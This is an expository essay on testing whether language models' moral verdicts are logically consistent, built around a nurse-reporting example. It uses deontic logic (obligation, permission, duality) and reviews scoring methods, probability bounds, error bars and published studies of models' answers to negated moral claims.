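# Testing whether language models' moral judgements are deontically consistent

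## Obligation, permission and what it means for moral claims to cohere

A deontic claim is a claim that someone must, may or must not do something, and deontic logic is the study of how such claims bear on one another. Large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots, make deontic claims when people ask them for moral advice. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) lists whether to report a colleague among the questions people typically put to chatbots. Suppose a nurse has seen a colleague take painkillers from the ward's stock. One user describes the case to a model and asks whether the nurse must report the colleague, and the model answers yes. Another user describes the same case in a fresh conversation and asks whether the nurse may stay silent, and the model again answers yes.

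If a model's answers include both that a nurse must report something and that she may stay silent about it, they contradict each other, and we can see this without a view on nursing ethics. Testing a model for deontic consistency means collecting answers like these and checking them against each other, which doesn't require a list of right answers. It does require exact definitions, because some pairs of answers sound contradictory in English but are not.

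### The three statuses of an act

X stands for an act, here reporting the colleague, and not-X for not doing it. OX is the claim that X is obligatory, PX that it is permitted, and FX that it is forbidden. Any one of these notions can define the other two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) follows the usual practice of starting from obligation, so X is forbidden when not-X is obligatory, and permitted when not-X is not obligatory. X is optional when neither X nor not-X is obligatory, which means both are permitted. On the traditional scheme, every act is obligatory, optional or forbidden, and no act is more than one of these.

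| Status of X | Must X? (OX) | May X? (PX) | Must not X? (FX) | May omit X? (P(not-X)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | yes | yes | no | no |
| Optional | no | yes | no | yes |
| Forbidden | no | no | yes | yes |

Permitted acts include both obligatory and optional ones. This differs a little from everyday speech, where "you may" tends to suggest "you may also choose not to". Optional acts need not be morally indifferent. A lecturer may be free to skip a faculty meeting even though it matters whether she goes, and volunteering for a dangerous job that nobody in particular has to do is both optional and admirable.

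Four yes-or-no questions allow sixteen patterns of answers, but only the three in the table describe a status an act could have. No row contains both of the model's answers about the nurse (yes, she must report; yes, she may choose not to).

### Contraries and contradictories

Two claims are contradictories when exactly one of them is true, whatever the facts. They are contraries when they cannot both be true but can both be false. "The nurse must report" and "the nurse may stay silent" are contradictories, so a model that accepts both is inconsistent, and a model that rejects both is equally inconsistent. "The nurse may report" and "the nurse ought not to report" are also contradictories if "ought" means "must".

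"The nurse should report" and "the nurse should not report" are contraries: they cannot both be true, but both are false if reporting is optional. This matters for testing because the most natural way to probe a model is to give it a claim and then the same claim with "not" added. Elkins and Chun do this with a hospital that wants to treat a patient who has refused treatment. One claim is that the hospital should override the refusal, and the other is that it should not. As they point out, a responder who agrees that it should is committed to disagreeing that it should not. But a responder who disagrees that it should not is not committed to agreeing that it should, because rejecting a prohibition does not amount to endorsing the act. A tester who overlooks this will count a sensible pair of answers, no to both claims, as an error.

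English wording can mislead in two other ways. "The nurse may not report" usually forbids reporting, but it can also mean that she is free not to report. And "ought" is often weaker than "must". "Although you can skip the meeting, you ought to attend" is sensible advice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, yet it becomes a contradiction if "ought" expresses obligation and "can" expresses permission. Here, "you can skip the meeting" denies only that you must attend. If the model had answered that the nurse *should* report, a charitable reader could take that as a recommendation, which would be consistent with the later answer that she may stay silent.

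### Why the rules hold

So far the rules rest on definitions and on a table that most people will find obvious. Standard deontic logic, the best-known formal system in the field, supports them by ranking all the ways the nurse's situation could turn out, which logicians call possible worlds, from morally best to worst. The best worlds are those that no other world surpasses, and the logic assumes that there is at least one. An act is obligatory if it happens in all the best worlds, permitted if it happens in at least one, and forbidden if it happens in none. If the nurse reports in some of the best worlds and stays silent in others, reporting is optional.

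Duality, the rule that PX holds if and only if O(not-X) does not, follows directly from the definitions of P and O. PX means that X happens in at least one best world, and O(not-X) means that X happens in none of them, so exactly one of the two is true. In the same way, "some swans are black" is true exactly when "all swans are non-black" is false.

The picture also shows why OX excludes O(not-X). There is at least one best world, and if both obligations held, X would both happen and not happen there, which is impossible. OX also implies PX, because if X happens in every best world, it happens in at least one. Equivalently, an act that is not permitted is not obligatory.

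The last two derivations assume that there is a best world, but duality does not. This matters because some philosophers believe in genuine moral dilemmas, where a person is obliged to do X and also obliged not to do it, for example after making incompatible promises to two friends. These philosophers reject the rule that OX excludes O(not-X), but they can keep duality. The table then gains a fourth row, with yes to both "must" questions and no to both "may" questions, and the nurse answers do not fit that row either. The ranking picture would also need repair, because if there were no best worlds, every act would count as obligatory.

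Many apparent dilemmas disappear once we distinguish a duty that carries some weight from a verdict about what to do, all things considered. Someone with a lunch appointment and a choking child has a reason to keep the appointment, but all things considered she must take the child to hospital. Standard deontic logic is most plausible as a logic of such verdicts. An answer that mentions both the nurse's loyalty to her colleague and her duty to patients is not yet contradictory, so a fair test has to ask the model for its verdict.

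Some logicians reject the idea that an act is obligatory when it is done in every acceptable world. Any world in which I post a letter is a world in which I post it or burn it, so on this view an obligation to post the letter implies an obligation to post it or burn it, which sounds absurd. *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics* argues that avoiding such paradoxes requires defining obligation through comparisons of better and worse instead. Consistency tests can still use the threefold classification of acts, which needs only the definitions, the freedom to swap logically equivalent descriptions, and the rule that OX excludes O(not-X). A person can accept all of these and still deny that a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it.

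Duality concerns one act in one description. Three further constraints reach beyond that:

- Agglomeration: someone who ought to do A and ought to do B ought to do both A and B, a principle that holds automatically in the best-worlds picture but that some friends of moral dilemmas deny.
- Ought implies can: an agent is obliged to do only what the agent is able to do, although van Berkel and Lyon (2020), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, distinguish ten readings of this, one of the weakest being simply that OX excludes O(not-X).
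- Paraphrase invariance: a verdict should stay the same when someone rewords the case or the question without changing its meaning.

### Coherent and correct

We can find fault with a model's moral answers without knowing the right ones. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the general argument and applies it to chess, forecasting and legal decisions. If the true answers to several questions must be related in a certain way, then a set of answers that lacks that relation contains at least one mistake. For example, a team cannot win the World Cup without getting through the group stage, so a forecasting model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If the second figure is lower, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, whatever happens in the tournament. The check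 does not show which answer is wrong. A single violation establishes inconsistency, but passing many checks does not prove that the model is consistent everywhere.

The same reasoning applies to the nurse's case. Moral theories will differ on whether reporting is obligatory or optional, and perhaps some imply that it is forbidden. But on every theory the act belongs in some row of the table, and the model's pair of answers matches none of the rows, so it is wrong on all of them.

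Moral claims raise a complication that football does not. Fluri and colleagues assume that a correct answer exists even when nobody knows it, but some philosophers deny that moral claims are true or false at all. If those philosophers are right, it is unclear how one moral claim could follow from another or contradict it, a problem known as Jörgensen's dilemma. A common response is to distinguish laying down a norm from reporting one. An official who tells a driver "you may park here for one hour" may be granting permission, whereas a passer-by who uses the same words is describing an existing rule and can get it wrong. A model has no standing to grant the nurse permission, so its answers are more like the passer-by's, and no single consistent code both requires her to report and lets her stay silent. Even someone who rejects this response should be troubled if two users with the same facts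 get opposite answers about whether she may stay silent.

A model's moral judgements can be coherent and still be bad. Suppose a model answers that the nurse must stay silent, that she may stay silent, that she need not report and that she must not report. These answers are consistent with one another but, on most views, amount to terrible advice. A model that treated every act as optional, including murder, would also pass every test of duality. The test rules out thirteen of the sixteen possible patterns of answers but gives no grounds for choosing among the other three.

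### Recognising an inference and respecting it

A faster test might be to ask models about logic directly, roughly as Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) did in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave models a premise such as "It is obligatory to answer your question" and a conclusion such as "It is permitted to answer your question", and asked whether the conclusion follows. Their problems cover eleven patterns of inference, some valid and some not, with contents that range from common sense to made-up words. The five models date from 2024, so their scores are out of date, but one error is still instructive. Most of the models did relatively badly on the step from OX to PX, even though they tended to accept the logically equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory".

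The wording of permission seems to explain part of this. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rejected the inference from "You must take care of your health" to "You can choose to take care of your health", and its written reasoning took "can choose to" to mean that the matter is optional. That reading is defensible, because in ordinary English, telling people that they can choose to do something suggests that they can choose not to. The item therefore tests usage at least as much as the logic it was meant to test.

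To test for the kind of consistency in the nurse example, the tester instead gives the model a case and asks for a verdict on one question. The tester then asks the related question in a separate conversation, without supplying a premise or asking the model to judge an inference. Only the tester compares the two verdicts. Success at either task does not guarantee success at the other, just as a person can get the inference right in a logic class and then give two friends incompatible advice.

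Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, study separate answers of this sort because a model that can state a moral principle may still violate it. In one of their cases, the manager of a public library system must divide limited funds between busy branches and small ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, called giving resources to the smaller branches the "morally correct decision" in one reply. In another, it said that funding the busy branches "could be considered morally justifiable". Nokhiz and colleagues use AI agents and human annotators to translate free-text replies into logical formulas. Here, funding the smaller branches is translated as obligatory and funding the busy ones as permissible. If the manager cannot do both, the replies contradict each other in the same way as in the nurse example.

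I don't think it is a strong example of incoherence, because calling a decision morally correct need not mean that every alternative is forbidden.

The two prompts also supplied different facts, which can justify different verdicts. In one, rural branches would gain far more from the money than city branches would. In the other, an even split would overwhelm the busy branches and lower total library use. Asking directly whether an act "must" or "may" be done, while keeping the facts of the case fixed, avoids both difficulties.

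### Where the answers come from

The models that people consult have usually been trained in two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns only to predict text, so it continues a prompt in whatever way its training data make likely. Developers then apply preference tuning, which trains the model toward answers that people or other models rate as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to a prompt, and training favours the kind they prefer. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model does much of the comparing under a set of written principles. Elkins and Chun note that optimising for human preferences does not by itself guarantee that a model handles "not" correctly. It also does not guarantee that answers to separate questions agree, because a rater who approves of "yes, the nurse must report" typically does not see what the same model told somebody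 else about staying silent.

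## How a principle is turned into a test and a score

Software engineers often have to test a program whose correct output nobody knows. One method, metamorphic testing, is to run the program on several related inputs and check that the outputs are related as they should be. Fluri and colleagues present their consistency checks as an instance of this method.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned the idea into a largely automatic procedure for models that forecast events. They start from a base question, generate logically related questions, ask the model each one separately and score the answers as a set. One of their ten rules is that the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to one. A moral test can use the same procedure with the rules of deontic logic in place of those of probability.

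### From a principle to a violation rate

To test duality with the case of the nurse, the tester writes one description of the case and adds "Must the nurse report her colleague?" to one copy and "May the nurse stay silent?" to another. By duality, exactly one of the answers should be yes.

The description has to specify anything that could legitimately change the verdict, such as what the nurse knows and what she can do. It should also specify which standard applies, such as morality or the law. Otherwise, a model can answer "she must" by one standard and "she may stay silent" by another without contradicting itself.

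The next step is to check that the questions constrain each other. Paleka and colleagues used a second model call to reject any set that lacked the intended structure, such as one where a supposed negation did not exactly negate the original. Fluri and colleagues checked their reworded questions by hand and favoured soundness over completeness, meaning that they would rather miss some faults than record a false one. This policy suits moral questions even better than forecasts, because "may not" and "ought" are so easily misread.

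The tester then puts each question to the model in a fresh conversation, so that the model cannot see its first answer and fit the second to it. Huang (2026) argues in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that separate calls cannot coordinate, so agreement between them has to come from something stable in the model. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) also resets the model's context between scenarios so that one judgement cannot affect the next.

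The last steps, translating and scoring the answers, are mechanical. A yes to "must she report?" becomes OX, a yes to "may she stay silent?" becomes P(not-X), and a no to either becomes the negation of that formula. The violation rate is the share of answer sets that match no row of the table of statuses. Refusals and unreadable replies need to be reported separately, because a model could otherwise get a low violation rate by declining to answer the hard cases.

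### What each kind of answer can record

| Answer format | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no to one question | Whether one claim holds | Whether a "no" to "must she?" means optional or forbidden |
| Yes or no to "must she?" and "may she?" in turn | All three statuses, and one contradictory combination | Doubt and strength of view |
| Obligatory, optional or forbidden | The status directly | Doubt, unless the tester adds an option for it |
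| Rating of acceptability | Strength of view, and which course the model favours | The point on the scale where "permitted" begins |
| Free text | Reasons, conditions, doubts | The status, until a coder assigns one |

A single answer of "obligatory", "optional" or "forbidden" cannot contradict itself, so a consistency test needs a second question. The natural choice is to ask the same question about the omission, which here is staying silent. If reporting is obligatory, silence should be forbidden. If reporting is forbidden, silence should be obligatory, and if reporting is optional, silence should be optional too. Only these three of the nine possible pairs of answers are coherent.

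A test format that has no "optional" answer can make a consistent model look inconsistent. A model that treats reporting as optional will rightly disagree with both "she should report" and "she should not report". These statements are contraries, so both can be false, but a scorer who forgets this will record a violation. The same thing can happen when the only choices are "report" and "stay silent". A model that treats both as acceptable has to pick one arbitrarily, and if it picks differently in two conversations, its judgement appears to have changed.

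The same format can also hide violations. Suppose a model says in one conversation that reporting is obligatory and in another that staying silent is optional. Those answers are incoherent, but if the tester had only asked the model to choose between reporting and staying silent, it might have chosen reporting every time and got a perfect score.

It is hard to say how often this matters in practice. In their polarity audit, Elkins and Chun found that agree-or-disagree answers over-counted genuine endorsement by 38% compared with human coding of the replies. But only one of the 198 replies in the human-coded sample explicitly judged the act permissible, so they conclude that coherent "optional" verdicts explain almost none of the swings they observed. This is reassuring about their data, but it is weaker evidence about what models would answer if "optional" were offered, since their prompts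 called for agreement or disagreement. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews the wider evidence on forced choice and finds that researchers dispute even the direction of its effect. It also mentions a spot check in which five of six free-text answers from GPT-4 were balanced between the two poles offered.

An "undecided" option doesn't solve this, because it expresses the judge's uncertainty, and someone can be certain that reporting is optional. Fluri and colleagues let a model answer yes, no or undecided when they asked it whether to grant bail, which suits a decision that has to go one way or the other. A tester who wants to record both uncertainty and optionality should offer "undecided" and "optional" as separate answers.

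Ratings avoid the forced choice, but subtracting one from another loses information. Huang asks models to rate each of two opposed courses of action, in separate calls and on several scales, and uses the difference between the ratings to estimate the model's stance. A difference of zero can mean that both courses are entirely acceptable or that neither is, so it is better for a deontic test to keep the two ratings separate. Acceptability ratings also shouldn't be held to the forecasters' rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation must sum to one. A model that rates the acceptability of reporting at 0.9 and of silence at 0.8 is not breaking any rule, because both can be permitted.

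If the tester asks instead for the probability that reporting is permitted and the probability that it is forbidden, the sum rule does apply, and the tester has to decide how large a gap counts as a violation. Fluri and colleagues measured how far the sum was from one and called a gap above 0.2 a strong violation. Paleka and colleagues object that this measure treats 0.89 and 0.01 as no worse than 0.5 and 0.6, since both sums miss by 0.1. They want a miss to count for more when a probability is close to zero or one, so they treat the probabilities as prices and compute the guaranteed profit a trader could make against the model. For 0.5 and 0.6 the profit is about 0.01, which they adopt as the threshold, and for 0.89 and 0.01 their formula gives nearly 0.06.

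Free text lets a model express any of the verdicts, but a coder must then classify each reply. Huang had a second model record which course each reply chose, with a category for replies that committed to neither. Coders from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored. Elkins and Chun, by contrast, found that a model used as a coder merged the different kinds of abstention and so could not replace people. The two results are compatible, since identifying which of two courses a reply recommends is easier than telling "optional" from "it depends" or from a polite refusal. A deontic test needs the harder distinction. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) uses intermediate formats, comparing a free one-sentence reply with replies that must open with a verdict word or with "yes" or "no".

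### Limits on answer rates

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a yes in one conversation and a no in the next. Two contradictory answers might therefore show only that the model is undecided. Sampling each prompt many times lets researchers test whether the answers could all have come from judges who are each coherent but disagree with one another.

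Imagine a panel in which every judge has a coherent view of the nurse's case. Some hold that reporting is obligatory, some that it is optional, some that it is forbidden. Each conversation draws one judge at random, who answers one question. However the panel divides, every judge accepts exactly one of "reporting is permitted" and "reporting is forbidden", and nobody accepts "obligatory" without accepting "permitted". So the rates of yes answers must satisfy

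p(permitted) + p(forbidden) = 1 and p(obligatory) ≤ p(permitted).

The reasoning goes back to George Boole, the nineteenth-century logician, who asked what limits logical relations between events place on their frequencies. Abramsky (2020) gives a general answer in *Classical logic, classical probability, and quantum mechanics*: if m claims cannot all be true together, their probabilities add up to at most m − 1. "Permitted" and "forbidden" cannot both be true, so their rates sum to at most 1. Their denials cannot both be true either, so the rates of "permitted" and "forbidden" also sum to at least 1. "Obligatory" cannot be true together with "not permitted", so the rate of "obligatory" is at most the rate of "permitted".

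The two conditions are the only limits on the rates for these three questions, because any rates that satisfy them could come from a panel of judges in which a share p(obligatory) consider the act obligatory, a share p(permitted) − p(obligatory) consider it optional, and the rest consider it forbidden.

In an invented example, a model asked over many conversations says that reporting is obligatory 30% of the time, permitted 55% of the time and forbidden 60% of the time. The second condition holds, since 0.30 is less than 0.55. The first fails, because 0.55 + 0.60 = 1.15, an excess of 0.15. If 60% of a panel of coherent judges think reporting is forbidden, at most 40% can think it permitted, so no such panel could have produced these rates. However we pair answers to the "permitted" question with answers to the "forbidden" question, at least 15 in every 100 pairs will contain two yeses. We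 can't tell from the excess which of the two rates is off. It might come from a general tendency to answer "yes".

Psychologists have used the same kind of test on human choices for some time. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies it to people who chose repeatedly between pairs of items. The test can distinguish switching between consistent rankings from having circular preferences. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) applied the method to 20 language models that chose between gambles. If every choice comes from some consistent ranking, the rate of choosing A over B plus the rate of choosing B over C can exceed the rate of choosing A over C by at most 1. Across this and three other standards of transitivity, they report substantial and systematic violations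 in many of the models.

Song and colleagues also avoided sampling. They read the probability that each model gave to the first token (a word or part of a word) of its answer. This gives exact rates, but it requires access to the model's output probabilities, and they left out commercial models such as GPT-5 partly because that access is unreliable. A model that reasons at length before answering has to be sampled even if its output probabilities are available, because its answer depends on its reasoning, which can vary between runs.

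### What the limits miss

A model that ignores the case and tosses a fair coin for every question labels the act "obligatory", "permitted" and "forbidden" half the time each. It satisfies both conditions, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 ≤ 0.5. It gives each answer as often as a panel split evenly between judges who require reporting and judges who forbid it. Similarly, Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always answers 50% passes three of their ten checks, including those for negation and rewording.

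The limits also have to be checked separately for each scenario, because deviations in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. If the rates for the nurse add up to 1.15 and the rates for another case add up to 0.85, the average is 1.

The plain violation rate detects the coin-tosser, but it has the opposite weakness. If we randomly pair the answers from the example, where the yes rates were 55% and 60%, both are yes in 33% of pairs and both are no in 18%. So 51% of pairs violate the rule. If the model had said "forbidden" 45% of the time, exactly at the limit, the violation rate would still have been 49.5%. Nearly all of the 51% therefore comes from the model changing its answer, and very little from the excess over the limit. The two scores measure different things, so a tester should report both.

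### Baselines and noise

A violation rate is hard to interpret without knowing the rate that random answers would produce. For yes-or-no questions, that chance rate depends on how many are tested together. It is 50% for a pair of opposed questions and 81% for all four questions about an act, where 13 of the 16 possible answer patterns are violations. When each question has three possible answers, two random answers clash 67% of the time. A violation rate of 50% is therefore no better than chance on the pair, but much better than chance on the set of four.

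A more useful baseline is how often a model's answers differ when the same question is repeated. Fluri and colleagues put identical forecasting questions to a model four times and found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations in their rewording test. In the nurse example, two answers to "is it permitted?" differ in 49.5% of pairs and two answers to "is it forbidden?" differ in 48%, which averages 48.75%. The violation rate of 51% is only 2.25 points higher. This difference is the square of the 15-point excess (0.15² = 0.0225), and the same relation holds for any pair of rates when the conversations are independent. A steady excess of 15 points can therefore be hard to see in a comparison of violation rates, which is a good reason to compute it directly.

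Reversing a question changes its wording as well as its meaning, and repeating the same prompt can't show how much the wording matters. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) controls for this by rewording the claim while keeping its polarity and every number in the prompt. For the nurse, the equivalent would be to reword "may she stay silent?" If answers differ as much between the two versions of "may" as they do between "may" and "must", the test has not shown a failure of duality, because rewording alone could explain the difference.

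Small samples can produce an excess by chance. With 20 conversations per question, the excess in the nurse example has a standard error of about 0.16, so a measured excess of 0.15 could easily be chance. With 200 conversations, the standard error falls to 0.05. The problem is worse when a tester averages the absolute values of the excesses across scenarios, because positive and negative errors then no longer cancel. With 20 conversations per question, a model that met the limit exactly, with rates near one half, would show an average excess of about 0.13.

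Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, offers a correction that moral tests could adopt. He asks models for the probability of some claim directly, and in separate calls for the pieces from which probability theory would compute it, such as how likely a source is to be careful and how likely the claim is if it is. The gap between the direct answer and the computed one should be zero. He puts some of the questions in three wordings and treats each measured gap as a true gap plus wording noise with variance σ². The persistent gap is then

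√(average over items of (mean gap)² − σ²/3),

where the mean is over the three wordings and the subtraction removes the noise that averaging three of them leaves behind.

Before the correction, the Chinese model GLM 5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, equivalent to roughly six or seven percentage points for probabilities near one half. After it, GLM's persistent gap was less than half that size, with an interval that extended down to zero. Gemini's was as large as before and clearly above zero, so averaging its answers over repeated questions would not help. DeepSeek V4-Pro was almost exactly right on most items and reliably wrong on a few, a pattern that an average alone would hide. These results are for judgements of probability, and the models may rank differently on duties, but noise can be separated from lasting incoherence in the same way.

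### Counting scenarios, not answers

Suppose a tester writes 20 scenarios and collects 100 answer sets for each. The model contradicts itself every time on five scenarios and never on the other fifteen, so the violation rate is 25%. Because the answers within a scenario are nearly the same, the tester should calculate the uncertainty from 20 scenarios, five of which produce contradictions. The usual formula then gives a 95% interval from 6% to 44%. Treating all 2,000 answer sets as independent would give a much narrower interval, from 23% to 27%.

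Real data fall between these extremes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a standard error that adjusts to how correlated the scores within a group are. If they are perfectly correlated, the whole group counts as one observation, and if they are unrelated, each score counts separately. A bootstrap does much the same by resampling. The tester draws 20 scenarios at random from the 20, with repeats allowed, keeps all the answers that belong to each, recomputes the score and does this a few thousand times. The spread of the results gives the interval. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples whole groups in this way. Resampling by group can make only a modest difference. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas with 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups, it widened the intervals by 11% to 27% and left the ranking of models unchanged. Moral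 tests tend to have far fewer groups and far more answers in each, so resampling by group could widen their intervals more.

Huang's study is a good example of basing intervals on the number of dilemmas rather than the number of calls. It made more than 1.35 million calls about twenty dilemmas, but its intervals rest on at most eighteen of those dilemmas. Huang notes that the calls make the cell estimates stable but don't add degrees of freedom. More calls measure a model's answers to these dilemmas more precisely, but they don't show how it would answer a new one.

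Even resampling by scenario is unreliable with so few scenarios. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the usual normal-theory confidence intervals fail with fewer than a few hundred data points, and that adjusting them for grouped questions does not fix the problem. A tester with money for another 10,000 calls will usually learn more from writing new scenarios than from repeating the nurse scenario.

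## Obligation and permission as duals: asking for and against the same act

A tester can find out what status a model gives to the nurse's reporting by asking whether she must report, whether she may, whether she must not and whether she need not. The answers to any two of these questions constrain each other.

| Pair of questions | Rule | Answers that break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Must she? / Need she not? | Exactly one yes | Two yeses or two noes |
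| May she? / Must she not? | Exactly one yes | Two yeses or two noes |
| Must she? / Must she not? | At most one yes | Two yeses |
| May she? / Need she not? | At least one yes | Two noes |
| Must she? / May she? | "Must" requires "may" | Yes to "must", no to "may" |
| Must she not? / Need she not? | "Must not" requires "need not" | Yes to "must not", no to "need not" |

The first two rows apply duality to reporting and to staying silent. Of the thirteen incoherent patterns of four answers, twelve violate at least one of these rows. The thirteenth answers yes to "must" and "must not" and no to the other two questions, which is the pattern of a genuine moral dilemma. A tester who wants to stay neutral about dilemmas can therefore score only the first two rows, which leaves only that pattern unflagged.

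A model that gives the same answer to every question fails the tests in the first two rows. But a model that always answers no passes the test of "must" against "must not", and one that always answers yes passes the test of "may" against "need not".

### Where the "not" goes

In "she must not report", the "not" applies to the act, so the sentence forbids reporting. In "she need not report", it applies to the obligation, so she has no duty to report but is free to do so. Logicians call this a difference in the scope of negation. It is easy to miss in English because the choice of verb marks it. "Must" and "have to" are near synonyms, but "she must not" forbids the act, while "she does not have to" only removes the duty. The difference is also easy to mistranslate, since the German "sie muss nicht" looks like "she must not" but means "she need not".

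A model that reads "need not" as "must not" will give contradictory answers about optional acts without having contradictory moral views. Ozeki and colleagues tested five models for this mistake. Llama-3.1-8B accepted the step from "not required" to "not permitted" in 45% of items, while the other four never did. More models accepted the step from "permitted not to" to "must not" (you are allowed not to drive, so you must not drive). Llama-3.1-8B accepted it in 53% of items, Microsoft's Phi-4 in 33% and Llama-3.3-70B in 30%. The two OpenAI models always rejected it.

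Acceptance was also uneven across the valid steps. All five models accepted the step from "not obligatory" to "permitted not to" in at least 93% of items. The step from "not permitted" to "obligatory not to" follows from the same rule, yet acceptance ranged from 67% to 93%. GPT-4o accepted it in every item with ordinary content but in only 45% of those that contradicted common sense. When Ozeki and colleagues asked the model to reason step by step, its overall acceptance rate for this step fell from 72% to 32%. The wording may be part of the problem, since "it is mandatory not to litter" is an odd way to forbid littering, and "forbidden" is a safer word for a probe.

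Newer models might not make the same mistakes. A tester can check this easily by asking the same four questions about a rule that nobody disputes, such as whether a chess player must castle, or must not, when castling is legal but not forced. A model that gets the chess questions wrong misunderstands the English wording, and this will also affect its answers about the nurse.

### When "must" is already in the sentence

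Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, tested how words of obligation in a sentence affect models' judgements of it. They inserted "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" into everyday sentences such as "I play with the boy's cars" and asked models whether the result was deontic. GPT-4o answered yes for 2% of the original sentences and 98% of the altered ones. For the other five models compared, the rate rose from at most 4% to between 54% and 96%. Nobody has a duty to play with toy cars, so Park and colleagues conclude that the keyword overrides the context.

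Given the question asked, the models' answers can be read more charitably. "I must play with the boy's cars" expresses an obligation, whether or not the speaker has one, so a model that labels it deontic has classified the sentence correctly. People also respond to the word "must". Park and colleagues asked 100 participants how far such sentences implied an obligation, and adding "must" raised the average rating for everyday sentences from 1.90 to 3.33. The researchers treat this shared sensitivity as normal and use "bias" only for cases where models go beyond human judgement. GPT-4o's ratings rose much more, from 0.10 to 4.90, but the participants' scale started at 1, so the two sets of ratings are not directly comparable.

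Some of their other results also favour the charitable reading. When asked whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the Korean model Exaone almost never answered yes for everyday sentences, with or without a keyword, though other models did. Park and colleagues also wrote 110 cases in which something gets in the way of a duty, such as a family emergency on the morning of a promised shift at a food bank. Adding "must" to these made little difference to the models' verdicts on whether the person still had to comply, and the small differences went in no consistent direction. So the keyword strongly affects how a model labels a sentence, but there is little sign that it changes the verdict on a case.

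Four labelled examples and an instruction to reason also reduced the effect, lowering the average rate of yes answers for everyday sentences with a keyword from 88% to 28%. One of the examples was "Parents should bring flowers to a dinner party", labelled as not an obligation, so some of the improvement probably came from explaining what the question meant.

Park and colleagues also tested negation, and GPT-4o labelled 98% of the negated everyday sentences deontic, the same as for the affirmative ones. This says little about whether it took account of the "not", because the only negated form they name is "must not". "I must not play with the boy's cars" states a prohibition, so "deontic" is still the correct label. "I do not have to play with the boy's cars" would be a better test, because it contains a keyword but denies the obligation. The negated set may include sentences like this, since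 "have to" was one of their four expressions, but they report no separate rate for them. A better experiment would compare "must not" with "do not have to" and ask whether each sentence imposes a duty to do the act, a duty to refrain, or neither.

A duality test should describe the case without words like "must" and "should". If the description of the nurse's ward mentions that "staff must report missing stock", a model may repeat that rule instead of giving its own verdict. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) found that models use these words less often than people do when giving advice. The eleven models it tested used them 13 to 34 times per 10,000 words, compared with about 48 to 51 times for people. A tester who relies on unprompted advice will therefore find fewer explicit obligations to score.

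### The polarity audit

Elkins and Chun tested 16 models on opposed claims about the same act. Eight were American commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and four were Chinese, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.6. The other four were small open-weight models, with one to four billion parameters, that anyone can download. Developers have since released successors to most of them. The 14 dilemmas came from seven domains, two from each. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The models saw one of four proposals:

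- He should rob the store.
- He should not rob the store.
- He should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store.
- He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store.

Each model answered each version of each dilemma 30 times, for a total of 26,880 replies before unreadable ones were removed. The models were prompted to answer "agree" or "disagree" first, then give several numerical scores, and then write a paragraph of reasoning.

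To put the answers on one scale, Elkins and Chun count agreement with an affirmative proposal, or disagreement with a negated one, as endorsement of the act. They treat this proxy as an upper bound on genuine endorsement. Their Negation Sensitivity Index (NSI) is the gap between the highest and lowest endorsement rates across the framings:

NSI = max P(f) − min P(f),

where P(f) is the proxy endorsement rate under framing f. It runs from 0, where framing makes no difference, to 1, where endorsement goes from never to always.

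| Proposal | Chinese | American | Small open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should do the act | 37% | 25% | 24% |
| Should not do the act | 21% | 34% | 77% |
| Should pursue the goal even if it requires the act | 39% | 32% | 31% |
| Should not pursue the goal if it requires the act | 44% | 57% | 100% |

The robbery produced some of the largest swings. When the proposal changed from "should rob" to "should not rob", endorsement of robbery on this proxy rose from 52% to 100% for the small open-weight models, from 40% to 98% for the American models, and from 25% to 41% for the Chinese models.

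Across all the dilemmas, GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash were the most stable models, both with an index of 0.18. Phi-4-mini and LLaMA-3.2-1B were the least stable, at 0.86. Size and price did not fully explain the differences, since Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71, worse than one of the small open-weight models. Reasoning seemed to help, since xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 0.20 with it and 0.47 without it. Removing the randomness from the models' answers did not reduce the index.

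The fourth proposal accounts for the 100% figure and the largest swings, but it is a poor test of duality. Someone who denies that the repairman should abandon his daughter if rescuing her requires a robbery is saying only that he may save her. The "must" in the proposal describes what the rescue would require and does not impose a duty. Elkins and Chun warn that the third and fourth proposals change more than the polarity, so only the first two matter here.

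### What the human coders found

Two annotators read 198 of the replies and judged the overall stance of each. They classified 110 as opposing the act, 64 as supporting it, 12 as uncertain, 11 as refusals or invalid, and one as treating the act as permissible but not required. The annotators agreed on about 82% of the stances, and the project lead settled the rest.

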